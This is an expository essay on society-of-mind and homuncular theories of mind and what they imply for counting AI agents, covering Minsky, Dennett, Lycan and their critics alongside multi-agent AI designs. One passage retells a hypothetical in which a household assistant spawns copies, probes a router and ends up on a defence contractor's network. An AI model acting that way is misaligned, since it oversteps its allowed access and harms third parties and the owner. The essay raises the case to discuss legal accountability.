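# Is a single mind already a collective? Society-of-mind and homuncular views, and what they imply for AI systems

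## What it means for an agent to have agents as parts

In its general form, the society-of-mind view is that a single mind consists of many simpler workers, none of which has the abilities of the whole. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, named the view, and philosophers and psychologists have reached similar views by other routes. If the view is true of people, it is hard to say how an individual differs from a group, since a group also consists of many workers who together do what none of them does alone. The same difficulty is more tangible in AI systems, because engineers can build what looks like one system out of many parts, and can do so in several ways.

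A phone assistant answers a user's question with one reply in one voice. At least four different constructions could produce that reply, though most users would take the assistant for a single thing.

The simplest is one dense neural network, in which the whole network works on every piece of text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does). It also describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text, at each stage of processing, to a few of many sub-networks, the experts, so that only 3.8 billion of 26 billion parameters are at work at a time. Google's *Gemma 4*, the company's announcement, presents the mixture as the faster model and the dense network as the better one. Someone chatting with them would struggle to tell which was which. Human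 raters who compared answers blind put the dense model at 1451 and the mixture at 1438, each give or take 8 points, on an Elo scale like the one chess players use. A gap of 13 points means that the dense model's answer wins about 52 times in 100. (On a hard test of command-line work the gap was much wider, 36 against 14.)

The assistant could also be an ensemble, which combines the answers of several complete models or of several runs of one model. Model Council, a product from the AI search company Perplexity, is an ensemble of the first kind. It puts one question to three models at once, and a further model reviews the results and merges them into a single answer, noting where the three agreed and disagreed (Design Compass, *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs*, 2026). *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) describes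 the second kind, called self-consistency, in which one model works through the same problem several times and the system keeps the answer it reaches most consistently.

Or the assistant could be a lead agent with others working under it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a design. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts other agents, typically three to five at a time. Each has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. They search separately and send their findings to the lead agent, which combines them into a single report. Another agent adds the citations before the report goes to the user. In the June 2025 version, the lead agent could not steer the others while they worked, and they could not coordinate with each other.

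Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give a reason to care how many things the user was dealing with. They imagine a household in 2030 whose owner lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap agents to probe the router. Three months later the FBI is at the door, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Are the assistant and its copies one culprit or eighteen? Arbel and colleagues hold that the law will have to use sanctions to steer AI agents, and that a sanction on the wrong one deters nobody.

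### Agents, subagents, aggregates and group agents

An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by its having goals and information and acting on them. A cat waiting at a gap in the skirting board is an agent, because we can predict its next half-hour fairly well by supposing that it wants the mouse and has noticed where the mouse went. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out a similar definition from the philosopher Christian List, in which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. Neither definition mentions consciousness or a body.

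Much depends on what "well explained" means. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything, even a stone, counts as a rational agent if we may assign it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Such a description yields no false predictions, but no interesting ones either, so they use the term "non-trivial agent" only for systems that would behave differently if the mechanisms around them were different.

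A subagent is a part of an agent that can itself be described as having goals and information. If a company is an agent, its sales department is a subagent, since it has targets, knows things about customers that the accountants don't, and will defend its budget even when the company would do better to cut it. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any agent that another agent starts and instructs. Anthropic's "subagents" are subagents in the stricter sense only if the lead agent and its workers together make up one larger agent, and whether they do is part of what is in dispute.

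An aggregate is a set of agents whose joint behaviour is only the sum of what each does. For example, if shoppers in a supermarket empty the bread shelf by noon, their individual purchases fully explain the result, and we don't need to suppose that the crowd wanted the shelf empty.

A group agent is a collective that forms and acts on attitudes of its own. A court, for example, treats its rulings as binding years after the judges who wrote them have retired, and may be committed to a position that several of its sitting members think mistaken. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Philip Pettit count companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities as group agents. On many accounts, such a collective differs from a random collection of people because it has a way of deciding. Fourie cites Virginia Held's argument that nobody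 can hold a random collection of people morally responsible, but that a collective with a decision procedure is different. Others think there are no group agents. Manuel Velasquez, also in Fourie's survey, objects that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in the "as if" sense in which people attribute them by analogy or by legal decree.

The phone assistant shows how hard it can be to tell the categories apart. Three models that answer the same question without seeing one another's answers are, up to that point, much like the shoppers. A fourth model then reads all three answers and issues one. The way the models are connected does not make it obvious whether that step is a decision procedure or just one more agent using three sources.

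### Three questions that often run together

Discussions of the society of mind tend to conflate three questions: whether a mind has parts, whether those parts are themselves agents, and whether the whole has a unity that groups lack. A psychologist who shows that recognising faces and understanding speech rely on separate machinery has shown that the mind has parts. To conclude that a person is a committee, we would also need evidence that the parts are agents and that the whole has no more unity than a group, and the findings about faces and speech don't establish either claim.

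Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a small machine-learning system that illustrates the gap. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, one common design has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action *a*, which leads to a reward *r*. The critic takes no actions in the world but supplies a function *q* that predicts the reward of any action, so the predicted reward is *y* = *q*(*a*). The actor adjusts its choices to make *y* as high as possible, while the critic adjusts *q* to minimise a loss ℓ(*y*, *r*), which measures how far the prediction is from the true reward. Neither part has the objective of maximising *r*. Yet the pair behaves as if it did, because once the critic predicts well, whatever raises *y* tends to raise *r* too. Jørgensen and colleagues account for this by showing that a simpler model, with a single agent choosing *a* to maximise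 *r*, faithfully summarises the model with two.

This system has two parts on any definition of an agent, since its designers wrote it as two. Whether they count as agents depends on the standard. Both qualify under the behavioural test of Jørgensen and colleagues, because each adapts to the other in order to score better. Someone who requires an agent to represent the world and have a preference about it might say that neither qualifies, and that the critic is a curve that an algorithm fits to data.

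Listing a system's parts and their goals also leaves open whether the parts form a single agent. A sales office could have the same incentives as the program. A salesman takes the actor's place, and his bonus depends on a forecaster's estimate of the revenue his pitches will bring in. The forecaster takes the critic's place, with a bonus that depends on how close the estimates come to actual revenue. The pair will act much as if it wanted revenue, but hardly anyone would say that the two people form a third mind. Someone who regards the program as one learner and the sales office as two employees may well be right, but needs a reason other than the parts and their goals, which are alike in both cases.

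Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent whenever treating it as a single goal-directed agent successfully predicts what it does, and they are willing to consider an improvising jazz ensemble or a school of fish on those terms. Many philosophers think the unity of a mind requires more than that. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better mechanisms for keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed to one purpose. On his account, a quarrelsome company and an indecisive person could be agents to a similar degree.

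### How a language model works

All four constructions of the phone assistant use language models, and whether such a model could contain agents depends partly on how it works internally. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list, which for Gemma 4 has about 262,000 entries. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

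A model's weights, which make up most of its parameters, determine the probabilities it outputs. During training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, has it predict each next token, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The weights stay fixed after training, so an ordinary conversation doesn't change them.

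The words "Michael Jordan plays", an example from Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind* (2026), can show what the weights do if each word is treated as one token. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. In the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, this list has 5,376 numbers and passes through 60 layers, according to *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Every component of the network works on this same record, which researchers also call the residual stream.

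Each layer has a feed-forward step and an attention step. The feed-forward step processes each token's hidden state separately, and in a mixture-of-experts model it contains the experts. Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token so far, the model keeps a key, which labels the kind of information there, and a value, which holds the information. When the model processes a later token, it also computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and mixes the matching values into the later token's hidden state, with the best matches counting most. In the example, attention carries information about "Michael" to "Jordan". Feed-forward steps then combine the two names into one person and retrieve the association with basketball from the weights. A further attention step carries that association to "plays", which makes "basketball" a likely next word.

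Beckmann and Butlin count the many links that carry information between tokens in Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta. It has 80 layers and, by their count, 8 attention heads (units that each look up information separately) in every layer. When it processes the 101st token of a text, it can consult 100 earlier tokens, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers.

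Companies run a model's trained weights on many machines, so an assistant need not correspond to a single machine. One processor may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between machines, with successive steps computed in New York, Texas and California. Only the text of a conversation, and the keys and values the model has computed from it, are specific to that conversation. The seventeen copies in the story by Arbel and colleagues could be seventeen conversations that share one set of weights.

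Even in a plain dense network, with no separate experts or other agents, it can be unclear where the individual begins and ends. The hardware is a poor candidate because it serves unrelated users at the same time. The weights are not much better, because they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, settles on a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin lean instead towards the model as it runs within one conversation, because attention carries so much from each step to the next. If a service swaps one model for another halfway through a chat, they would accept that the user has been talking to two individuals. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who thinks successive steps are too weakly connected to form a lasting individual.

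Rival accounts of the society of mind disagree about how simple a part can be and still count as an agent, whether central cognition divides into modules, and whether unity is a matter of behaviour, shared information or consciousness. Minsky builds minds from parts that are not themselves intelligent. The homuncular functionalists start from functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state depends "on the way it functions, or the role it plays" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). They divide each role among smaller workers, so they must stop a regress in which each worker's skill has to be explained by another worker. Defenders of massive modularity argue that specialised mechanisms also carry out reasoning, which Jerry Fodor, who wrote the classic account of modules, denied. Some philosophers conclude that minds and groups are the same kind of thing, others that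 no mind can have minds as parts, and others that minds differ from groups in how closely their parts share information.

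## Minsky's society of mind

Minsky's theory grew out of an attempt to build a robot that could look at a structure of children's blocks and copy it. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT, began working with their students to connect a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer, a project that took several years. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, recounts that no method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. The team ended up with hundreds of small programs, and Minsky wrote that this experience did more to suggest societies of mind than anything he had learned about psychology.

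The order of AI's successes supported the same view. A program from 1956 solved hard problems in logic, and one from 1961 solved college-level calculus problems, but by Minsky's account robots that could arrange blocks into simple towers came only in the 1970s. He attributed this to the variety of knowledge involved. Neither expert program held more than a hundred or so facts, most of them much alike, whereas a child with blocks has to combine what she knows about shape, balance, space and time with a memory of what she has already done. He concluded that a mind needs many different mechanisms and that no single principle underlies them all. He and Papert drafted a book on the idea in the mid-1970s but abandoned it as premature, and Minsky published *The Society of Mind* on his own in 1986.

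### Builder

In *The World of Blocks*, an early section of the book, a child is making a tower, and an agent called Builder is in control of her mind. Builder turns on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on a new block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Adding even one block is too big a job for a simple agent, so Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Find needs See to pick out a block. Get needs Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to take hold of it, and Put needs Move again and then Release. The division continues down to agents that work individual muscles.

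Minsky's "agent" is much simpler than a system with goals and information. Singh puts the simplest agents on the scale of a subroutine, a short part of a program that does one job.

Minsky calls Builder an *agency* when he considers everything it accomplishes with the help of the agents it turns on, and an *agent* when he considers it as one piece of machinery. To someone watching from outside, the agency seems to know how to build towers. As an agent it knows nothing, and someone who looked inside would find a few switches that turn one another on and off. Similarly, a driver uses a steering wheel to turn the car and doesn't care how it works, while a mechanic sees a part that turns a shaft that turns a gear.

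If no part of Builder knows how to build, the skill must lie in how the parts connect, and Minsky thinks this isn't mysterious. His example is a box that can hold a mouse because each of its six boards blocks one direction. He imagines a philosopher who argues that the box can't hold the mouse, since no single board can contain one and six times nothing is nothing. He thinks the words "life" and "mind" likewise describe how large assemblies work, and that it is a mistake to look for a little of either in the smallest pieces.

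At every step, Minsky checks that no agent in his theory is itself intelligent, and if an agent has to do anything complicated, he replaces it with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise, he writes, the theory would resemble the chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed, which had a man hidden inside. This rule is also how he stops the regress of workers inside workers.

For Minsky, wanting requires both persistence and some description of the wanted state inside the machine. He calls a machine that has both a difference-engine, an idea he took from the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Its subagents respond to differences between the described situation and the actual one, each acting to reduce the difference that set it off. Builder puts its tower up again if someone knocks it down, which looks like wanting, but a stacking routine with no description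 of a finished tower doesn't qualify. Minsky also thinks it futile to ask whether a difference-engine *really* wants anything, since physicists can predict the path of a rolling ball by treating it as a machine whose goal is to lower its own energy. He thus accepts the looseness that Jørgensen and colleagues try to remove with their "non-trivial" agents.

### How the society holds together

Builder and its helpers form a hierarchy, in which each agent takes instructions from above and passes instructions below. Minsky calls it a "bureaucracy" but cautions that Builder is not much like a human manager. It doesn't choose which agent does what, because the wiring already determines that, and it has no plan for accidents. The hierarchy isn't strict either. If the child can't tell whether she is looking at two blocks or three because one stands in front, See could answer if Move shifted the front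 block, but Move has to use See to avoid hitting things. Each is then working for the other, and they need some short-term memory to keep track of which job was interrupted.

Agents also compete. In *Conflict*, another section of the book, the child has an agent called Wrecker that knocks things down. Wrecker and Builder both depend on a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, and they conflict when the tower is high enough to smash but could still go higher. Minsky supposes that such a conflict weakens the higher agent, so Play-with-Blocks becomes less able to hold off rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, it also weakens Play, the agent above Play-with-Blocks, and then Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise. The *Glossary of Terms*, an MIT page of definitions from the book, states it in general form: the longer a conflict lasts among an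 agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors.

The principle works without any agent understanding the dispute. Agents lose influence simply because their conflict lasts, so the rule suits parts that know nothing. Singh describes a more sophisticated version, in which "mental managers" respond to a conflict by bringing in another agent with a different view of the problem, so that the disagreement disappears. That would be a better way to run a mind, but the managers would need to be much more capable.

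Memory also keeps the society from starting over every time. Minsky explains it with the K-line, short for "knowledge-line", a wire-like agent that attaches itself to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. In an example from *Re-membering*, a person once solved a problem *P*, and a K-line called *kP* recorded which agents were active at the time. When she later faces a similar problem *Q*, something in her mind activates *kP*, which turns the old agents back on to work alongside those that *Q* has already aroused. Minsky's student Kenneth Haase compared this to smearing your hands with red paint before mending a bicycle. Every tool you use will have a red mark, and next time you can take out all the red tools at once.

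On this view, remembering returns part of the mind to an earlier state. Minsky (1979), in *K-Lines*, calls the result a partial mental state, meaning the state of only some of the agents. A complete revival would wipe out whatever the person was currently thinking about. *Societies of Memories* adds that a new K-line can attach to the older K-lines that were active when it formed, instead of to all the agents those K-lines connect to. This requires fewer connections, but the person will tend to remember only what she recognised at the time.

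K-lines bring back agents, but understanding a sentence such as "Jack is flying his kite" also takes structure, which Minsky represents with frames. In *The Society of Mind*, a set of MIT course slides, Muco (2015) repeats Minsky's comparison of a frame to an application form with blanks. The blanks usually have defaults that hold until better information arrives, so a listener can assume there is wind and a string though nobody has mentioned either. Frames can also share blanks. Singh gives Minsky's example of a cube, where each viewpoint has its own frame but the frames share the cube's sides, so a person walking around it need not work out the whole object again.

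Some agents do not interact with the outside world. Minsky imagines dividing a brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain could notice that the A-brain was repeating itself and stop it without knowing what it was trying to do, much as a management consultant can see that a firm is stuck in a loop without knowing its trade. The B-brain could also interrupt useful work, such as adding a long column of figures, because it mistakes the work for a loop. Minsky suggests this is why some people find such work so boring. Other agents prevent particular mistakes. A suppressor blocks an action after the bad idea has occurred, and a censor intercepts the state of mind that usually precedes the idea.

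### Communication without a common language

Minsky thinks most agents couldn't understand messages from one another. The agencies that recognise voices and those that recognise faces very probably represent things differently and share no code. Communication is even harder between smaller agents. Two human languages are hard to translate because each word has many meanings, but two tiny agents may have nothing in common to translate. Add, for example, turns Get on without telling it what a block is.

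In general, then, one agent can only arouse states in another. Singh's apple example shows how this could convey a good deal of meaning. When someone recognises an apple, a kind of K-line that Minsky calls a polyneme switches on one state in the colour agency, another in the shape agency and another in the taste agency. The sender needs no information about how the colour agency represents red, because a connection formed during earlier successes leads to the right state. Similarly, a fire bell sends office workers to the stairs and firefighters to the engine without containing instructions for either.

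Singh thinks the most common form of communication in the theory may involve no messages. For example, one agency may record a cup's position relative to the body and another its position relative to the room, with a link that updates the second record whenever the first changes. Each agency then already has the information it needs. Only large agencies exchange anything like sentences, and even then the receiver has to rebuild the idea in its own terms and may get it wrong.

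Signals also take time to travel, so no part of the mind can have current information about all the others. When you meet a friend, one agency may receive signals about his face before signals about his voice, while another receives them in the opposite order. The mind has no master clock to determine which came first.

### The self

People still feel that each of them is a single self. Minsky describes the usual picture as a screen in the head on which the senses project the world, with a Self who watches and decides. He argues that this explains nothing, because the Self would need a mind of its own to understand what is on the screen. He adds that a thing without parts has no pieces we could use to explain it.

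Minsky thought the idea of a single self was useful. A person has one body, which can't be in two places at once. We have to remember whom we told a secret, and whom to hold responsible. We also find it hard to think two similar thoughts at once, because they need the same agencies. These are good reasons to treat a person as one thing in daily life, but Minsky thought that doing so was a grave obstacle in psychology.

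Minsky replaces the ruler with a set of ideas that each person has about what she is and what she ought to be. These ideas mostly keep her from changing too quickly. A plan that takes ten years will fail if any passing wish can cancel it, so the slowest-changing agencies, the ones we call character, have to hold the others to it. They can't control the others directly. Minsky describes keeping himself awake over a dull problem by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. In his analysis, an agency called Work couldn't turn off Sleep directly, so it used a fantasy to arouse Anger. He thinks evolution removed such direct controls because an animal that could turn off hunger or pain would soon die.

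### Is a person then a group?

Minsky sees a person as a collective because everything she does is the work of many parts, none of which is in charge of all the rest. He does not see her as a collective of persons, because the lowest-level parts are switches, which have no beliefs, wishes or minds, unlike the members of a human group. For this reason, Singh warns against taking the word "society" too literally. People are general-purpose and can leave one group and get on in another, whereas Grasp is useless without Move and See.

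It is less clear whether agencies in the middle of the hierarchy are subagents. The abandoned 1976 draft, which Singh quotes, describes "sub-persons" whose conversations inside the head really happen, but also denies that any agent has significant intelligence by itself. In the 1986 book, Minsky writes that tiny agents can't know enough to negotiate, but that the larger agencies for building and wrecking in an actual child might learn to. Builder could ask Wrecker to wait for one more block in return for a louder crash. An agency that strikes such bargains is a subagent by any reasonable standard. The theory therefore permits subagents between the switch and the whole child, but Minsky gives no test for where they begin.

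Minsky explains both a person and a company by what their parts do and how those parts are connected, and he names nothing that a whole person has and a well-run company must lack. He compares the mind's ways of handling conflict with legal systems and corporate policies. If a person and a company differ in kind, his theory places the difference in their members. Philosophers who think a mind has a special unity will find that the theory leaves that unity unexplained.

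### Criticisms, and a later reply

The evidence for Minsky's theory is thin. The robot showed that a society of mindless programs can stack blocks, but not that a child stacks them in the same way. K-lines and B-brains were conjectures, supported mainly by how well they fit everyday experience. Minsky expected colleagues to complain about the lack of detail, and he answered in a 1977 paper that a theory's details are beside the point if machines that use it can't be made to think.

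Minsky proposed testing the theory by building a machine, but Singh, who worked with him at MIT and admired the book, reports few attempts to implement very much of it. Singh blames the presentation, which scatters the mechanisms over many short sections. Some researchers did use parts of the theory. Pattie Maes built a planning system based on the book's ideas, Robert Hearn used several kinds of K-line and frame to run a simulated robot, and Jaime Carbonell's work on reasoning from past cases borrowed the idea of recalling how one reached a solution, including the wrong turns. Meanwhile, Newell's Soar, a rival theory that derives all of thought from a small set of mechanisms, went through a series of working versions. Singh suspects that Minsky was ahead of his time. A less favorable explanation is that the theory gives programmers very little idea of what to write, because every agent may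 be a different sort of process.

The more serious gap concerns control. Non-compromise determines when an agent with internal conflict loses control, but not which rival should replace it. Applied strictly, it would also make a mathematician drop any proof that had her stuck for a week, so Minsky needs ideals and imaginary professors to keep her working. Choosing the next agent also seems hard in practice. Singh reports that designers of blackboard systems, in which specialised programs read from and write to a shared workspace, had serious trouble deciding which program should act next. According to Singh, nobody had built such a system with hundreds of programs, let alone the millions a mind might need.

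*Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) describes a design with a vast number of small agents, only some of them active at a time. Each active set amounts to a different "way to think", such as recalling a similar case or simulating what will happen next. Agents called critics detect problems, such as a failure to predict an event. Every critic that recognises the current situation becomes active and votes for a selector, an agent that switches on another way to think. In the simplest version, the selector with the highest total is chosen. A subtler version learns from experience which choices worked in which circumstances. Links between the agents' records keep the inactive agents up to date, so the system doesn't have to start over after a switch.

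This fills the gap with a definite rule, where the book had only a principle about which agents lose. The rule is also simple enough to satisfy Minsky's requirement that no part be intelligent. It is unclear whether it would work at scale, because the critics must correctly identify what kind of trouble the system is in, and that judgement requires much of the intelligence. In 2004 many of the critics were only English sentences that the designers had yet to turn into programs.

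Language models have since cast doubt on the other half of the theory, Minsky's claim that intelligence comes from diversity and not from any one good principle. Engineers build these models by repeating the same kind of layer and train them by a single rule, yet the models manage much of the common sense that defeated the programs of his day. This is evidence against his claim as a guide to engineering, but weaker evidence about what a finished mind is like inside, because training may produce specialists that nobody designed. The 2026 experiments on a "society of thought" in language models examine this possibility.

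## Homuncular functionalism and its critics

Minsky kept intelligence out of his agents so that nobody could accuse him of hiding a homunculus (Latin for "little man") inside the machine. A homunculus raises the same problem as a Self who watches a screen in the head. If a little man looks at the picture that the eyes send to the brain, his own sight needs explaining, and putting a smaller man inside his head only repeats the problem, without end. Descartes warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain, as Balderas Rosas notes in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (2014). But Descartes also suggested that the soul could look at the pictures there, which largely leaves the problem unsolved.

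Homuncular functionalists accept homunculi, or little men inside the head, but deny that they must form an endless series. In their view, a homunculus can legitimately help explain a person if it can do less than that person, and if its own helpers can do less still.

### How the regress stops

The psychologist Fred Attneave gave an early version of this answer in 1961. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes his remark that a regress follows "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If part of the work of seeing is done before anything reaches the homunculus, he has less to do than the whole person. He could even contain a smaller homunculus, provided he does some work that the smaller one doesn't. Each homunculus then has fewer tasks than the one containing him, so the regress ends if the number of tasks is finite.

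*The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) tells a deliberately ridiculous story about how people tie their shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library. When someone ties a shoe, he fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and presses a button with those words on it, and wheels and levers do the rest. Fodor thought the story was poor but partly right. The instructions explain a good deal about how people tie shoes, and the little man is only a "representative pro tem" for whatever applies them, which psychologists couldn't yet describe. Fodor then gives the little man a staff. When he reads the instruction, he rings a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. The foreman supervises workers who search for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand.

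The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a general method in the 1970s, with artificial intelligence as his model. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes his description of a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer begins by dividing the job among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", freely describing them as if they were people, with purposes, information and strategies. He then breaks each into smaller and less clever workers. Once a worker needs only to pick the larger of two numbers when told to, a machine can replace the worker. Dennett says the homunculi have then been "discharged".

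Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett both fail. He complains first that Attneave's homunculi sit inside one another, whereas neurons lie side by side. This seems to take the image too literally. As Nizami himself observes, platoons belong to companies on an army's organisation chart, even though the soldiers merely stand next to each other on the parade ground. Attneave needs only the kind of nesting that the chart shows. Nizami's other complaint is harder to dismiss. Attneave and Dennett assume that something with purposes can consist entirely of things without any, and their method doesn't prove this. It describes what a successful explanation would look like, but to show that there is one for understanding English or recognising a face, somebody would have to divide that ability into simpler parts until none of them has purposes.

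### Recognising a face

In 1987, William Lycan, the philosopher who named homuncular functionalism, used a hypothetical example that Johnson (2009) describes in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*. A person sees a face and says a name. We can suppose that a face recogniser in her head does this, and then ask how the recogniser does it.

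One level down, the work is divided as in a small office. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face appears from the left, the right or the front. An analyser uses this to encode the features. A librarian looks for a matching code on file and, if there is one, reads the name on its tag. A public relations officer passes the name to the routine that moves the mouth.

At the next level, the analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the image and a scanner that codes each square of the grid. Below that, the scanner consists of a light meter and a device that outputs 1 for a dark square and 0 for a light one. The light meter works because certain chemicals react to light, which can be explained without saying that the chemicals are trying to do anything.

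The librarian's job can be broken down in the same way, though it seems to require the most knowledge. Suppose the grid has 64 squares, so that each face becomes a string of 64 digits. To compare two faces, he counts the places where their digits differ. Two views of the same woman might differ in 5 places, and views of two different women in 25. With a thousand faces on file, he gets a thousand counts and finds the lowest by comparing two at a time and keeping the smaller, which takes 999 comparisons. His whole job therefore needs only one worker who can tell whether two digits are the same, another who can add one, and a third who can pick the smaller of two numbers. These are Dennett's functionaries, and a pocket calculator has the parts to replace them.

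Lycan did not suppose that brains recognise faces this way. The process in the example also begins only when the input is a face seen from one of the three angles, so something must already have distinguished the face from other objects, which is a large part of the ability in question. A homuncular functionalist can divide that job up too, but until somebody does, the account still relies on a homunculus whose ability is unexplained.

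### Lycan's levels

Lycan rejected the idea of a single line between function and hardware, which many early functionalists had suggested by comparing the mind to a program and the body to the machine that runs it. On his account, nature has many levels, and we can describe anything at any level by its function or its structure. The analyser's function is to supply the librarian with a code, and its structure is a projector and a scanner, but "scanner" is also the name of a function. The same is true at every level until we reach things such as molecules, which have little or no purpose.

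In this view, a part's function is what natural selection established it to do. Lycan held that descriptions become gradually less purposive at lower levels of organization. He compared the organism to an institution and placed psychological capacities just below the whole organism, well above the anatomy of the brain. He considered a belief to be a state of affairs in one of the person's "departments or subagencies".

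The comparison with an institution is apt because a company has this structure. Its board sees the payroll department as a function, while the department's manager sees a few clerks with a computer. If no level is special, it is also hard to see why minds could not appear at levels larger than a single body. Ned Block made a similar point against functionalists with his imaginary case of a mind run by the population of China.

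Johnson objects that Lycan has put two kinds of thing in one hierarchy. A cell consists of molecules, and molecules consist of atoms. But a carrier of hereditary information is a segment of DNA described by what it does, not something made up of that segment. Johnson thinks psychological capacities are like the carrier of information. If he is right, nobody will ever find a face recogniser in the head the way anatomists found the heart, because "face recogniser" describes what many neurons do together.

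On Johnson's account, a list of homunculi is a list of functions, so it gives us no reason to think that a mind is a collective with workers as parts. A shop, for example, may handle complaints very well without a complaints department, because all the staff deal with them as they come up. Someone who lists "complaints" among the shop's functions is right, but has not identified another member of the organisation.

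### Can a part of a person think?

In the 1960s, psychologists were getting results by describing parts of people as evaluating, discriminating and remembering. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, explains that many philosophers disapproved because they thought only a whole person could do such things. Dennett defended the psychologists in 1969 by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. At the personal level, we explain what someone does by her sensations and activities, as when we say she took her hand off the stove because it hurt. At the subpersonal level, we explain it by what goes on in her brain and nervous system. Dennett claimed, controversially, that both kinds of explanation can be psychological.

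Drayson emphasises that Dennett distinguished personal from subpersonal explanations, but left open whether the beliefs in the first are the same things as the states in the second. Lycan and Fodor added that they are the same, so that each ordinary mental state is a state of some functional part of the person. Stephen Stich pointed out that, on that assumption, some states of the parts will not be ordinary mental states. The visual system turns differences in light into edges and surfaces, for example, but we have no beliefs about the equations involved and can't use the intermediate results in an argument. Stich called such states subdoxastic (below the level of belief). A part of a person can therefore carry information that the person doesn't have.

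In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse neuroscientists, and Dennett, of the mereological fallacy, which is ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. They draw on Wittgenstein's remark that only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, can we say that it sees, is blind, or is conscious. We say that a woman remembers where her keys are because she goes to the right drawer or tells us which one it is. Her hippocampus, a brain region she needs for this, can't do anything that would count as going to the drawer. On Bennett and Hacker's view, she remembers and her brain makes it possible for her to do so, just as a spring makes it possible for a clock to tell the time but doesn't tell the time itself.

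According to Balderas Rosas, someone can avoid the charge by using a psychological word in a derived, extended or figurative sense, or as a different word that happens to sound the same. In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), Dennett seems to rely on an extended sense. He agrees that parts of a brain don't have beliefs in the full sense, and ascribes to them only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of what people do. Wittgenstein's remark also covers whatever behaves like a human being, and Dennett had argued from the beginning that the method works because the subsystems behave enough like people for some of the same words to apply.

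The vocabulary in this dispute can do harm. If a neuroscientist concludes from "the hippocampus remembers" that the hippocampus must recognise its memories as memories, she has reintroduced the homunculus. If she means that it stores a trace that later affects what the animal does, and looks for the trace, Bennett and Hacker's warning doesn't apply to her. Balderas Rosas defends Dennett along similar lines, arguing that describing a part as recognising something sets a task in ordinary psychological terms, and that the psychologist must then show how simpler functions carry it out. The philosophers John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby would still object, because they think that a psychological explanation shows why an action was reasonable, and that only a person has reasons. Their view describes well how we explain one another's choices, but it is less plausible for explanations of how we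 see edges.

### Figdor's objection

Bennett and Hacker say that parts can't have the abilities of the whole person, and Dennett says that they have them only in a diluted form. Carrie Figdor thinks that parts may well have them in full. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, she argues that scientists routinely ascribe the same ability to a whole and to its parts, and nobody objects that this leads to a regress. For example, a planet rotates, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do.

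Psychologists also attribute mental abilities to parts of the brain. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed a model of how animals learn to predict. They intended it for people and dogs but suggested that it might also fit groups of neurons. Twenty years later, other researchers used it to simulate the activity of real neurons. A homuncular functionalist could answer that the neurons don't *really* predict. Figdor objects that if functionalists say this whenever psychologists find a mental ability in a part, no evidence could count against their theory.

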